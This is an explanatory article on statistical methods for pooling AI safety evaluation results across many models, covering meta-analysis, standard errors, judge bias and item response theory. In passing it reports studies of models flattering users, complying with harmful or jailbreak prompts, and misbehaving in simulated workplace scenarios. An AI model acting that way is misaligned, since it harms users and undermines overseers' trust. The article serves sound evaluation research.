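# Pooling safety evaluation results across many AI models with random-effects meta-analysis

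## What it means to pool results across models

Random-effects meta-analysis is a statistical method for combining many estimates of a quantity into one average while allowing the quantity itself to differ from source to source. Medical researchers use it to combine clinical trials, and AI researchers have begun to use it on tests of AI models, treating each model like a trial. Safety evaluations cover so many models that some method of this kind is necessary. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the results of 82 models on the same 5,694 prompts, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models. A commercial safety index that appeared in December 2026, described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), covers 56. Few people read 134 failure rates one by one, so most people see the results as short general claims, such as that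 newer models are safer or that some effect holds across models.

### One test and three kinds of claim

A safety evaluation measures how often a model does something that its testers count as unsafe. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran one on 21 open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave the models harmless and toxic prompts from four public collections and gathered about 7.1 million responses. Two language models acted as judges, each labelling every response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. A model's harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that draw unsafe compliance, and it is one kind of failure rate. On the OR-Bench collection, according to one judge's labels, the rate was 0.16% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.30% for Llama-3-8B, 11.70% for Airavata-7B and 29.71% for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

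The most modest claims people make from such results are only about the models in the study. For example, DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with toxic prompts far more often than Llama-3-8B did. Across the 21 models, the tendency to refuse harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the tendency to comply with harmful ones (r = −0.03). Testers can support such claims just by measuring each model well.

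Claims about a class of models need more evidence than claims about the tested models, because they extend to models nobody tested. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal and compliance are stable within a model family (models that share a developer and usually a base model, data or training method), and that the last stages of training therefore shape safety more than architecture does. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence about the tested models. It comes largely from a few generations of Llama and Qwen, and the tests comparing those two families gave p-values of 0.07 and 0.14, above the customary 0.05 threshold. Claims about classes also tend to change with the models and the test used. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an evaluation of agents driven by 12 models, found no consistent separation between open and closed models. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the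 Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 models on a different task and found the proprietary ones much safer.

Al Hasan and Biswas judge that one snapshot of a model family represents the family reasonably well, but they say their data cannot establish whether this will hold for future generations. That caution looks right. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models with automated attacks. The share of attacks that elicited harmful content was 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. These figures are rough because each model had only three runs, though Gemma 3 did worst in every run. Extrapolating from Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 would have predicted a further rise for Gemma 4, when the rate actually fell.

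It is easy to mistake a finding about the models a study tested for a finding about models in general. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, showed 11 models a set of posts in which people described a personal conflict and other Reddit users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster the opposite in 51% of cases. The paper's conclusion that "deployed LLMs overwhelmingly affirm user actions" goes beyond those 11 models. It may well be true, since they included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the average by itself does not establish it for models that weren't tested.

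### Chance error and real difference

A model's failure rate depends on the requests it is given and how its responses are judged. Nakao and Takemoto used a language model to help write 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as an instruction to ignore a sounding emergency alarm. Each model under test received a description of the room and the robot's skills, then one instruction, and either produced a plan of action or refused. A judge, GPT-5.4, compared the response with the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. A model's violation rate is the share of its responses in which the judge found at least one breach. Most other evaluations have a similar form. In *RAS* (2026), for instance, the judge gives a 1 to a response that helps with a harmful request and a 0 to any other, so the failure rate is the average of these scores.

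The rate is subject to chance error. It would have been somewhat different if the testers had used 270 other instructions, and it might also have changed if the models had answered the same instructions again with some randomness turned on. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger hypothetical set, and separates the effect of which questions were chosen from the randomness of a model's answers.

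With few trials, luck can change a model's score considerably. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 12 leading models in simulated workplace scenarios, with 20 runs for each model. If a model truly misbehaves in 10% of such runs, about one in eight batches of 20 runs will show no misbehaviour, and about one in eight will show four or more cases. Two identical models could therefore easily score 0% and 20%. Lynch and colleagues treat 20 runs as enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but too few to rank the models.

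The real difference between models is the difference that would remain if each one answered an unlimited number of prompts. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), the safety scores of models judged on their own behaviour ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. More testing will reduce the chance error in these scores, but it will not eliminate the difference between the two models.

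Pooling all the responses as if they came from one model hides the differences between models. *IndicSafe* (2026) gave each of ten models 6,000 prompts in South Asian languages and found that 18.7% of the 60,000 responses were unsafe. If the responses are treated as independent, the standard error of that figure is under 0.2 percentage points. But the unsafe rate was 49.5% for Qwen, 45.5% for Mistral, and at most 16% for Grok-3, which had 84% of its responses rated safe. The small standard error applies only to the average of these ten models. An eleventh model's rate might fall almost anywhere in that range, and another 60,000 responses from the same ten would not narrow it.

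Some of the real difference also comes from outside the models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live*, entirely because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the model. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, reasoning that a motivated attacker would use them that way. This is sensible for a buyer's guide, but it means that a gap between the two groups on the index is partly due to the difference in set-up.

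### From clinical trials to models

Medicine faced the same two kinds of variation long before AI. A single trial is often too small to settle whether a treatment works, and trials of one treatment differ in their patients, doses and settings. According to *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article*, scholars usually count Karl Pearson's 1904 report on typhoid inoculation as the first attempt to pool such results. *From Five-Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* identifies Beecher's analysis of the placebo effect across 15 trials as a later landmark. Gene Glass, working in education research, coined the term "meta-analysis" in 1976 for the statistical analysis of a collection of results from individual studies. *Meta-analysis and The Cochrane Collaboration* recounts that the practice spread through the social sciences in the 1970s and reached medical journals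 somewhat later. In 1979 the epidemiologist Archibald Cochrane reproached the medical profession for having no critical, regularly updated summary of its randomised trials. According to *From meta-analysis to Cochrane reviews*, the first centre for producing such summaries opened in Oxford in October 1992.

When testers apply the method to AI, each model corresponds to a trial, its responses to the patients, and the judge's verdicts to the recorded outcomes. The treatment effect becomes the effect estimate, the one number that testers measure for each model, such as a failure rate or the change in that rate between two conditions.

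Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) make the substitution explicitly in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*. They studied 64,380 attempts by AI agents to fix software bugs, to find out which habits go with success. The attempts came from 126 configurations, each a language model paired with a framework that supplies its tools and workflow, and each configuration "plays the role of one 'study'". A single regression over all the attempts would have mixed up what happens within a configuration with the differences between configurations, so they measured each habit's effect separately in each configuration and compared the effects. They found that 47 configurations fixed more bugs when the agent's actions produced errors at a lower rate, and 48 fixed more when the rate was higher. Researchers in other fields have made similar substitutions. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment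 via Phonological Subspace Analysis*, a 2026 paper on speech disorders, treats each of eight collections of recordings as a study.

Pooling across models differs from ordinary meta-analysis, which pools published papers. For example, *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) combines results that separate research teams reported on how well language models detect sentiment in text. Researchers who pool papers have to work with different measures and see only the results that others chose to publish. When pooling across models, one team runs the same test on every model and has all the results, including the unremarkable ones.

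### Where the analogy is weak

Trials in different hospitals enrol different patients, so their chance errors are unrelated and averaging tends to cancel them. Models in one experiment usually face the same prompts, so they share any error that comes from the choice of prompts. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, nine models answer the same 88 chat safety tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all nine models look safer than they are, and averaging their scores doesn't correct this. Shared prompts do help with comparisons. Miller points out that scores on shared questions are likely to correlate even between unrelated models, so subtracting one model's score from another's removes much of the chance error. Shared prompts therefore make estimates of the difference between models more trustworthy than estimates of their overall safety.

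A single judge has a similar effect, because any bias it has affects every model's rate. GPT-5.6 Terra graded all nine models in *K2-Horizon*. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, which agreed closely on needless refusals but differed substantially on harmful compliance, the more important measure for safety. Both judges were also among the models tested, as GPT-5.4 was in Nakao and Takemoto's study, so some models graded their own responses. Judges can also fail outright. In a trial run for *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, up to 70% of the judgments on unsafe prompts failed or were blocked, apparently because of the judges' own safety training. Published error bars seldom account for any of these problems, and Lynch and colleagues state that theirs exclude errors by the judge.

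Some models are also related to each other. Fourteen of Nakao and Takemoto's 72 models are medical versions of Llama, Qwen or Gemma models, and the study also includes the general-purpose originals. Seven of the nine models in *K2-Horizon* come from a single laboratory. Related models tend to fail in similar ways, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would.

Finally, researchers don't choose models at random. For *TukaBench* (2026), a test of attacks on models' safeguards in African languages, researchers chose models to cover open and proprietary systems, the major providers and several generations. The provider retired Grok-3 and Grok-4 partway through, so the study has only partial results for them. Al Hasan and Biswas chose only open-weight models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) warns of its own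 results for individual models: "Models are not random population draws." Clinical trials aren't random draws either, and medical meta-analysts have accepted this for decades, but they can usually say which patients and which treatment they have in mind. It is harder to say what population a set of AI models represents when the models range from small downloads to products that millions of people use, and many will be out of service within a year or two.

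### Common effects and random effects

The simplest way to pool is common-effect analysis, which assumes that every model has the same true effect. Under that assumption, results differ between models only by chance, and pooling them amounts to collecting one very large sample. This is reasonable for repeated runs of a single model, but not for a set of models in which one complied with 0.16% of toxic prompts and another with 29.71%.

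Random-effects analysis lets each model have its own true effect and assumes that these effects come from a shared distribution. It estimates the mean of that distribution, called the pooled mean, using formulas that account for both chance error and real differences between models. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a review that pools published experiments, gives the usual reason for preferring this approach, which is that the result can extend beyond the studies analysed to a wider population of possible studies. When the results come from AI models, the corresponding hope is to learn something about models that weren't tested. Learning more about the distribution requires testing more models, because putting ten times as many prompts to the same ten models tells the tester more about those ten but little more about the distribution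 they came from.

Random-effects pooling assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the analyst has no information about which models will have larger effects. The models don't have to be a random sample to meet this assumption, but it is still hard to justify for the sets of models that are ordinarily tested. For example, a tester who knows which half of the models are behind a filter also knows which half will probably look safer, and should account for the filter in the analysis.

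Researchers can also choose not to generalise beyond the models they test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares six models on a test of knowledge and reasoning, treating the questions as a random sample but the models as fixed. Its results can support claims about those six models but not about a new one, because the analysis does not assume a distribution of models that would include a new one.

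Random-effects analysis also doesn't guarantee that the pooled mean is meaningful. *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (2026), which applies the method to brain recordings, warns that when variation is extreme, the studies may have nothing in common, and interpreting the pooled effect then makes no sense. Ma and colleagues' error rates are close to such a case. With 47 configurations pointing one way and 48 the other, an average would have hidden their most useful finding.

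## Getting one estimate and one standard error for each model

Pooling starts from an effect estimate and a standard error for each model. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. Models with smaller standard errors usually count for more in the average. The analyst also uses the standard errors to estimate how much of the spread between models is due to chance, so a mistake at this step affects every later result.

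### Rates and contrasts

An effect estimate can be a model's absolute failure rate or a within-model contrast, which is the change in that rate when testers alter one thing and keep the test prompts the same. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) collected data for both. It gave 30 models access to simulated office software and 108 requests to do something plainly wrong with it, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men. Each request was tested in five languages and under two system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message). One system prompt told the model to refuse unethical requests, and replacing it with a neutral one raised the overall rate of harmful actions from 2.76% to 13.64%.

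Contrasts usually pool better than rates. The prompts, the judge and any filter all affect a failure rate, but they are the same on both sides of a contrast, so much of their influence subtracts out and the result is closer to the same quantity in every model. Bonás and colleagues had another reason for comparing each model with itself. One model with a very high rate can raise a language's average and hide whether the typical model got worse. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, acted harmfully on 1.23% of English requests and 40.22% of Hindi ones under the ethical prompt. Of the 30 models, 14 did worse in Hindi than in English, 4 did better and 12 tied.

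They tested this pattern with a signed-rank test, which treats each model as one observation and needs no standard errors. The test is a robust way to check whether models tend to move in one direction. However, it doesn't estimate how much the true effects differ between models, and it weights models equally whether they were tested on ten prompts or ten thousand.

Contrasts also leave out the model's failure rate, which anyone deciding whether to deploy it still needs. A contrast of zero can come from a model that never fails or from one that always fails.

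### The standard error of a rate and of a paired difference

If a model fails on a share p of n independent prompts, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that gives harmful answers to 40 of 200 prompts has a failure rate of 20% and a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 14.5% to 25.5%. This is standard statistics, but most reports of question-and-answer tests still had no error bars in November 2024, when Miller explained it to AI researchers and gave versions for paired and grouped questions.

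Now suppose the testers run the same 200 prompts again, each with an added sentence claiming that a manager has approved the request. This time 60 answers are harmful, a rate of 30%. The full results look like this:

| | Harmful with the sentence | Harmless with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful without it | 30 | 10 |
| Harmless without it | 30 | 130 |

The sentence changed the answer to harmful on 30 prompts and away from harmful on 10, so the difference is 20/200, or 10 points. An analyst who saw only the two rates would combine their standard errors as if they came from separate sets of prompts, which gives √(0.028² + 0.032²) = 0.043, or 4.3 points. The paired calculation scores each prompt +1 if its answer became harmful, −1 if it stopped being harmful and 0 if neither happened. The variance of those scores is 40/200 − 0.10² = 0.19, and the standard error of their mean is √(0.19/200)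 = 0.031, or 3.1 points. Pairing narrows the 95% interval from 1.6–18.4 points to 4–16. Without it, the testers would have needed nearly twice as many prompts for the same precision.

Pairing lowers the standard error here, as sharing prompts does when comparing two models, because a prompt that draws a harmful response in one condition tends to draw one in the other (the correlation in the table is 0.49). The 160 prompts that didn't switch affect the difference only by diluting it. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no data, ignores them and compares the 30 prompts that switched one way with the 10 that switched the other. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) applies the test to English and non-English results pooled from several models, but only as a check on a main analysis that groups results by the harmful behaviour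 requested. Making the test secondary seems right, because it treats every pair as independent and the same behaviours recur across models.

Published papers often report the two rates but not the switches, so a later analyst cannot do the paired calculation. The analyst can instead use p(1 − p), the variance for one model alone, as an approximation. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers and found that the variance of the question-by-question difference was usually close to this value. In the example above, the variance of the difference is 0.19, which lies between the variances of the two conditions, 0.16 and 0.21. Because Wang studied accuracy differences between models, the approximation is only a first guess for a safety contrast within one model, though it is probably better than treating the two runs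 as unrelated.

### The log-odds scale

Changes in percentage points are hard to compare when models have very different failure rates. A 5-point improvement is possible for a model that fails half the time but impossible for one that fails 1% of the time. Analysts therefore often convert rates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no floor or ceiling. A rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 20% becomes −1.39. With x failures in n prompts, the variance of the log-odds is approximately 1/x + 1/(n − x). For 40 failures in 200 prompts, the variance is 0.031, so the standard error is 0.18.

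The choice of scale can decide which models dominate the average. Al Hasan and Biswas's rates are 0.16% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 29.71% for DeepSeek-R1-7B. If both models had answered the same number of prompts and the analyst weighted each by the inverse of its squared standard error, as common-effect analysis does, Qwen would get about 130 times DeepSeek's weight in percentage points, because rates near zero have tiny standard errors. DeepSeek would get about 130 times Qwen's weight on the log-odds scale, because log-odds based on a handful of failures are very uncertain.

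A contrast on this scale is a log odds ratio. In the worked example, the odds of a harmful answer go from 40/160 to 60/140, a ratio of 1.71. Its logarithm is 0.54, with a standard error of about 0.17 if the analysis uses the pairing and 0.23 if it doesn't. The switches give an odds ratio of 30/10 = 3, with a logarithm of 1.10 and a standard error of √(1/30 + 1/10) = 0.37. Both ratios are valid, but 1.71 describes the change over the whole set of prompts, while 3 describes the change for a given prompt. The first is smaller because averaging over easy and hard prompts pulls the odds ratio toward 1. Using one kind of ratio for some models and the other kind for the rest would create artificial differences between the models.

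The gap can be large. Bonás and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.47 for switching from the ethical to the neutral prompt, whereas their two overall rates imply an odds ratio of about 5.6. We would expect this kind of gap if the reported figure holds the model and other conditions fixed.

Log-odds are harder to interpret, and they can make trivial changes look big. For example, an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the odds but adds only one failure per thousand prompts. A reasonable compromise is to pool on the log-odds scale, then convert the result to percentage points for a few starting rates.

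### Small test sets and zero failures

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and counted how often the interval contained the known true rate. The nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior.

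If a model misbehaves in none of 20 runs, then p = 0 and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 20 runs leave considerable uncertainty. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian one both reach up to about 16%. Either interval is fine for reporting a single model, but the usual pooling formulas need a standard error, and a standard error of zero would give the model infinite weight. Paired differences also have a standard error of zero if no prompt switches. Zero rates are common. Most of the 12 models that tied in Hindi and English had a rate of zero in both.

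When a model has no failures, its log-odds estimate doesn't exist, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The traditional fix is a continuity correction, which adds half a failure and half a success to the counts. This makes the estimate computable, but much of the result then depends on the correction. Three models with no failures in 20, 200 and 2,000 prompts get corrected rates of 2.4%, 0.25% and 0.025%, so they appear to differ by as much as a hundredfold although none of them failed. Adding 0.1 instead of 0.5 is just as defensible, and for the model with 200 prompts it cuts the corrected rate to a fifth and more than doubles the standard error. The correction can also create a false difference between conditions. If a model has no failures in 200 prompts under one condition and none in 50 under another, perhaps because many runs crashed, the corrected odds ratio is about 4.

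Dropping such models is worse, at least for rates, because it removes the safest ones. For an odds ratio, a model with no failures in either condition carries almost no information, but leaving it out narrows the conclusion to models that sometimes fail. The cleaner solution is to skip the separate estimates and fit a hierarchical model to the raw failure counts. This is a statistical model that estimates several levels, such as responses and AI models, together.

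### Repeated and related prompts

All these formulas treat each response as a separate piece of evidence. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) shows how wrong that can be. Keough tested eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using 350 prompts that sought praise or agreement. Each version answered under three conditions: without special instructions, with a short instruction to correct false premises, and with a longer reasoning procedure. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5. The 8,830 responses came from only 350 prompts, each used about 25 times.

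Some prompts draw flattery from nearly every version, so responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. Keough measured the correlation within prompts as 0.171. The design effect, the factor by which related observations inflate the variance of a mean, is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is their correlation. Because m is large here, even this modest correlation gives a design effect of 5.15. The 8,830 responses are therefore equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the correct standard errors are about 2.3 times those Keough first calculated.

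The factor of 2.3 applies to averages over the whole data set. It does not apply to contrasts, because the same prompts are on both sides and their influence mostly cancels. When Keough compared the three Gemini generations prompt by prompt, the evidence that they differed was still very strong (a test statistic of 243, against 294 for a test that ignored the prompts). The factor also does not apply to one version in one condition, because each prompt then has only one response, apart from some accidental re-runs. It matters again when an analyst averages over models that all answered the same prompts.

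Prompts can also be related without being identical. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small Qwen model on sets of 100 maths problems. Some sets used 100 different templates, and others used ten variants of each of ten templates. The standard deviation of the model's score across sets was 2.7 points in the first design and 9.2 in the second. For the ten-template sets, the ordinary formula gave a standard error of about 3.4 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. With a correlation of 0.74 within templates, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7. Multiplying 3.4 by the square root of 7.7 gives 9.4, close to the observed 9.2.

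Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds the products of the errors of all pairs of questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But the method needs a fair number of groups. Qiu applied the same idea by resampling whole templates, and the 95% intervals for the ten-template sets still covered the true value only 85% of the time.

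Safety tests have this problem too, because people often write harmful prompts by varying a known attack. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped the prompts of four attack collections by similarity of meaning and concluded that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their method assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate, so it may overcorrect. It also weights every group equally, which changes the estimates themselves. On one collection, the gap between two models' attack success rates fell from ten points to about two. Before choosing a standard error, an analyst has to decide whether to estimate the average over prompts or over kinds of attack.

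Asking the same prompt several times is the extreme case of related prompts. The variance of a model's mean score is (V + W/K)/n, where V is the variance of the true rate between prompts, W is the average variance of answers to the same prompt, K is the number of answers per prompt, and n is the number of prompts. Collecting more answers per prompt shrinks only the W/K term. If 200 prompts have true failure rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% and each is answered ten times, the correct standard error is 2.2 percentage points, but an analyst who treats the 2,000 answers as independent will get 1.1. The safe procedure is to average the answers to each prompt, then treat those averages as the data.

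Repeated answers help more in paired comparisons, where subtraction has already removed much of the variation between prompts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 12 points to reach significance without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 if the analyst also averages over many answers. Because answers vary randomly, some of the 40 prompts that switched in the worked example would have switched if the testers had run the same prompts twice, so 40 is not the number of prompts on which the added sentence mattered.

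### Errors the judge makes about every model

A judge can miss harmful responses and can flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the resulting bias for judges of correct answers. Applied to harmful responses, their formula is:

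measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

If a judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the measured rate will on average be 5 percentage points plus three quarters of the true rate. A model with a true rate of 2% will have a measured rate of 6.5%, most of it false alarms. Averaging over a hundred models will not remove this distortion. A contrast between two measured rates removes the 5 points but is still a quarter too small, so a true rise from 20% to 30% will look like a rise of 7.5 points.

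Analysts can invert the formula if people have labelled enough responses to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The number of labels then limits the precision of the corrected rate. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting an interval narrower than 10 points required about 200 labelled responses, even with unlimited test data. If the analyst uses the same labels to correct every model's rate, any error in them shifts all the corrected rates, and averaging over models doesn't reduce that error.

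The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges' accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, it scored 0.38 on those from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler shows that applying one correction to two such models can reverse the sign of the estimated difference between them and still give a narrow confidence interval. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* also notes evidence that judges tend to give higher grades to models of their own family and to longer answers, and proposes a regression that estimates such biases alongside the main result. These biases differ from model to model, so in a pooled analysis they look like real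 differences in safety.

A judge can bias the contrast between two conditions if it is more accurate in one than in the other. Bonás and colleagues used one judge for all five languages and checked it against a human on 83 cases, all in Portuguese. If the judge were more inclined to label responses harmful in Hindi, a language gap would appear in many models at once. Two other judges largely agreed with it, but Bonás and colleagues acknowledge that agreement "does not exclude correlated errors". Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. Keough had four judges score 1,200 responses three times each and found that about half of the scoring noise came from differences between judges, which a majority vote over one judge's repeated scores cannot reduce.

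### What a wrong standard error does to the pooled result

Suppose twenty models have exactly the same true effect, and each standard error is 2.3 times too small because the analyst counted repeated answers as independent. The variance of the estimates will be about five times what the standard errors imply. A random-effects analysis will attribute the excess, about 81% of the variation, to differences between the models' true effects, although there are none. The range it predicts for the next model's true effect will also be too wide.

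Standard errors that are too large hide real differences between models. In the worked example, ignoring the pairing raises the variance of the estimate from 9.5 to 18.5 squared points. If the true effects of a set of such models have a standard deviation of 3 points, and so a variance of 9, their estimates will have a total variance of 9 + 9.5 = 18.5. The unpaired formula attributes all of that variance to chance, so the analyst will conclude that the models don't differ.

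When only some of the standard errors are wrong, the weights are wrong too. If an analysis counts one model's ten answers per prompt as ten separate prompts, that model's standard error will be too small and its estimate will get too much weight in the average. Partial pooling, which pulls each model's estimate toward the group mean, will also pull that estimate too little.

Errors that all models share, such as those from an unusually easy set of prompts, are harder to notice because they move every estimate together. This shifts the pooled mean without adding to the spread of the estimates.

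## Whether different safety tests measure the same thing

Many published safety scores average over tests as well as over prompts. HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, tests each model on five benchmarks (fixed sets of prompts, each with a scoring rule) and reports one mean. This mean is easy to interpret if the benchmarks all measure the same property, but if they measure different properties, it depends on which benchmarks the evaluator included, no matter how many models are tested.

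### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. It explains each answer by a property of the test-taker and properties of the question. In safety testing the test-taker is an AI model, the question (or "item") is a prompt, and a pass is usually a safe response. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model passes an item is:

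P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's latent ability, which nobody observes directly, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. Discrimination sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability near that point. If an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a model with ability 1 passes it 73% of the time and a model with ability −1 passes 27%. With discrimination 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. An item that every model passes doesn't help distinguish between them, whatever its subject.

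On the log-odds scale, the formula is a(θ − b). A model's ability is therefore like the log-odds of its pass rate, adjusted for which prompts it answered, so two models can be compared even if they answered different prompts. The word "ability" comes from exams and can mislead, because on a benchmark of harmful requests a high ability may only mean that the model refuses a lot.

Ability estimates from item response theory can separate models whose raw scores are close together. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on 1,000 human-written attacks, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. That spread is less informative than it looks, because scores of 0.957 and 0.999 on 1,000 prompts correspond to 43 failures and 1 failure, so the ordering of the safest models depends on a handful of responses.

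AI benchmarks usually have few models and many questions, the reverse of most exams. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the fitting methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings when there are few models or their abilities don't follow a bell curve. Estimates for individual prompts can also be unstable. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* split its models into two halves and used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating prompts from one benchmark, AdvBench. In the second half, those prompts kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that limit extreme values raised this to 68%.

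### Eight benchmarks and more than one property

The same researchers gave 192 models more than 5,000 prompts from eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying variables, or factors, that can reproduce the correlations among many measured ones. For the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

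They named the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89, so they rank the models in nearly the same order. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which scores models on answering harmless requests that look harmful, are −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more harmless ones too. However, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such relationship among their 21 open-weight models.

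The other two factors are truthfulness, which is unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01), and contextual harm, which correlates with it at 0.65. The factor names are less certain than the correlations. Do-Not-Answer falls under truthfulness even though it is a collection of requests that a model should refuse. Contextual harm is based on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching strings of text, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Some criteria support three factors and others two, and the researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

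### What an unweighted average does

Suppose a suite has two tests of how models respond to harmful requests, one of how they respond to harmless requests, and one of truthfulness. The invented scores below are percentages, and higher is better on every test.

| Model | Refuses harmful, test 1 | Refuses harmful, test 2 | Answers harmless | Answers truthfully | Average of four tests | Average of three behaviours |
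|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 75 | 76.7 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 83.3 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 85 | 83.3 |

Model B is much stricter than A, but they have the same four-test average because B's gains on the two harmful-request tests exactly cancel its loss on harmless requests. C and D each improve on A by 20 points in one behaviour, but D's average rises twice as much, only because the suite tests that behaviour twice. Merging the two similar tests removes this double counting, as the last column shows.

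The real benchmarks behave in much the same way. Suppose an analyst rescales abilities on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard to have variance 1 and adds them up. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives the variance of such a sum as the number of scores plus twice the sum of their pairwise correlations, which here is 3 + 2(0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77) = 1.9. The covariance of OR-Bench-Hard with the sum is 1 − 0.67 − 0.77 = −0.44, so their correlation is −0.44/√1.9 = −0.32. Models that do better on OR-Bench-Hard therefore tend to get a lower total, even though it has a third of the weight.

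The cancellation also makes the models' averages more alike. The standard deviation of the three-benchmark average is √1.9/3 = 0.46, less than half that of any single benchmark. A random-effects analysis of the averages would therefore show far smaller differences between models than exist in either behaviour.

One statistical remedy is to reverse the sign of OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, this raised the mean correlation among the three tests from −0.18 to 0.78, and 25 well-chosen prompts could then reproduce the combined ranking almost perfectly (0.96, up from 0.79). But the reversed score counts refusing a harmless request as a success. The combined score is therefore a good measure of strictness, but few people would call it a measure of safety, so it is better to report the two behaviours separately.

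### Choosing the weights

Giving every behaviour equal weight is still a choice of weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written for people who build indices of countries, points out that if two indicators measure the same thing, that thing gets the sum of their weights. It also calls all weights "essentially value judgements". In the invented table, the average of three behaviours counts a point of truthfulness the same as a point of refusal, and nothing in the data supports that choice. An evaluator might reasonably weight them differently, for instance because one kind of failure does more severe harm.

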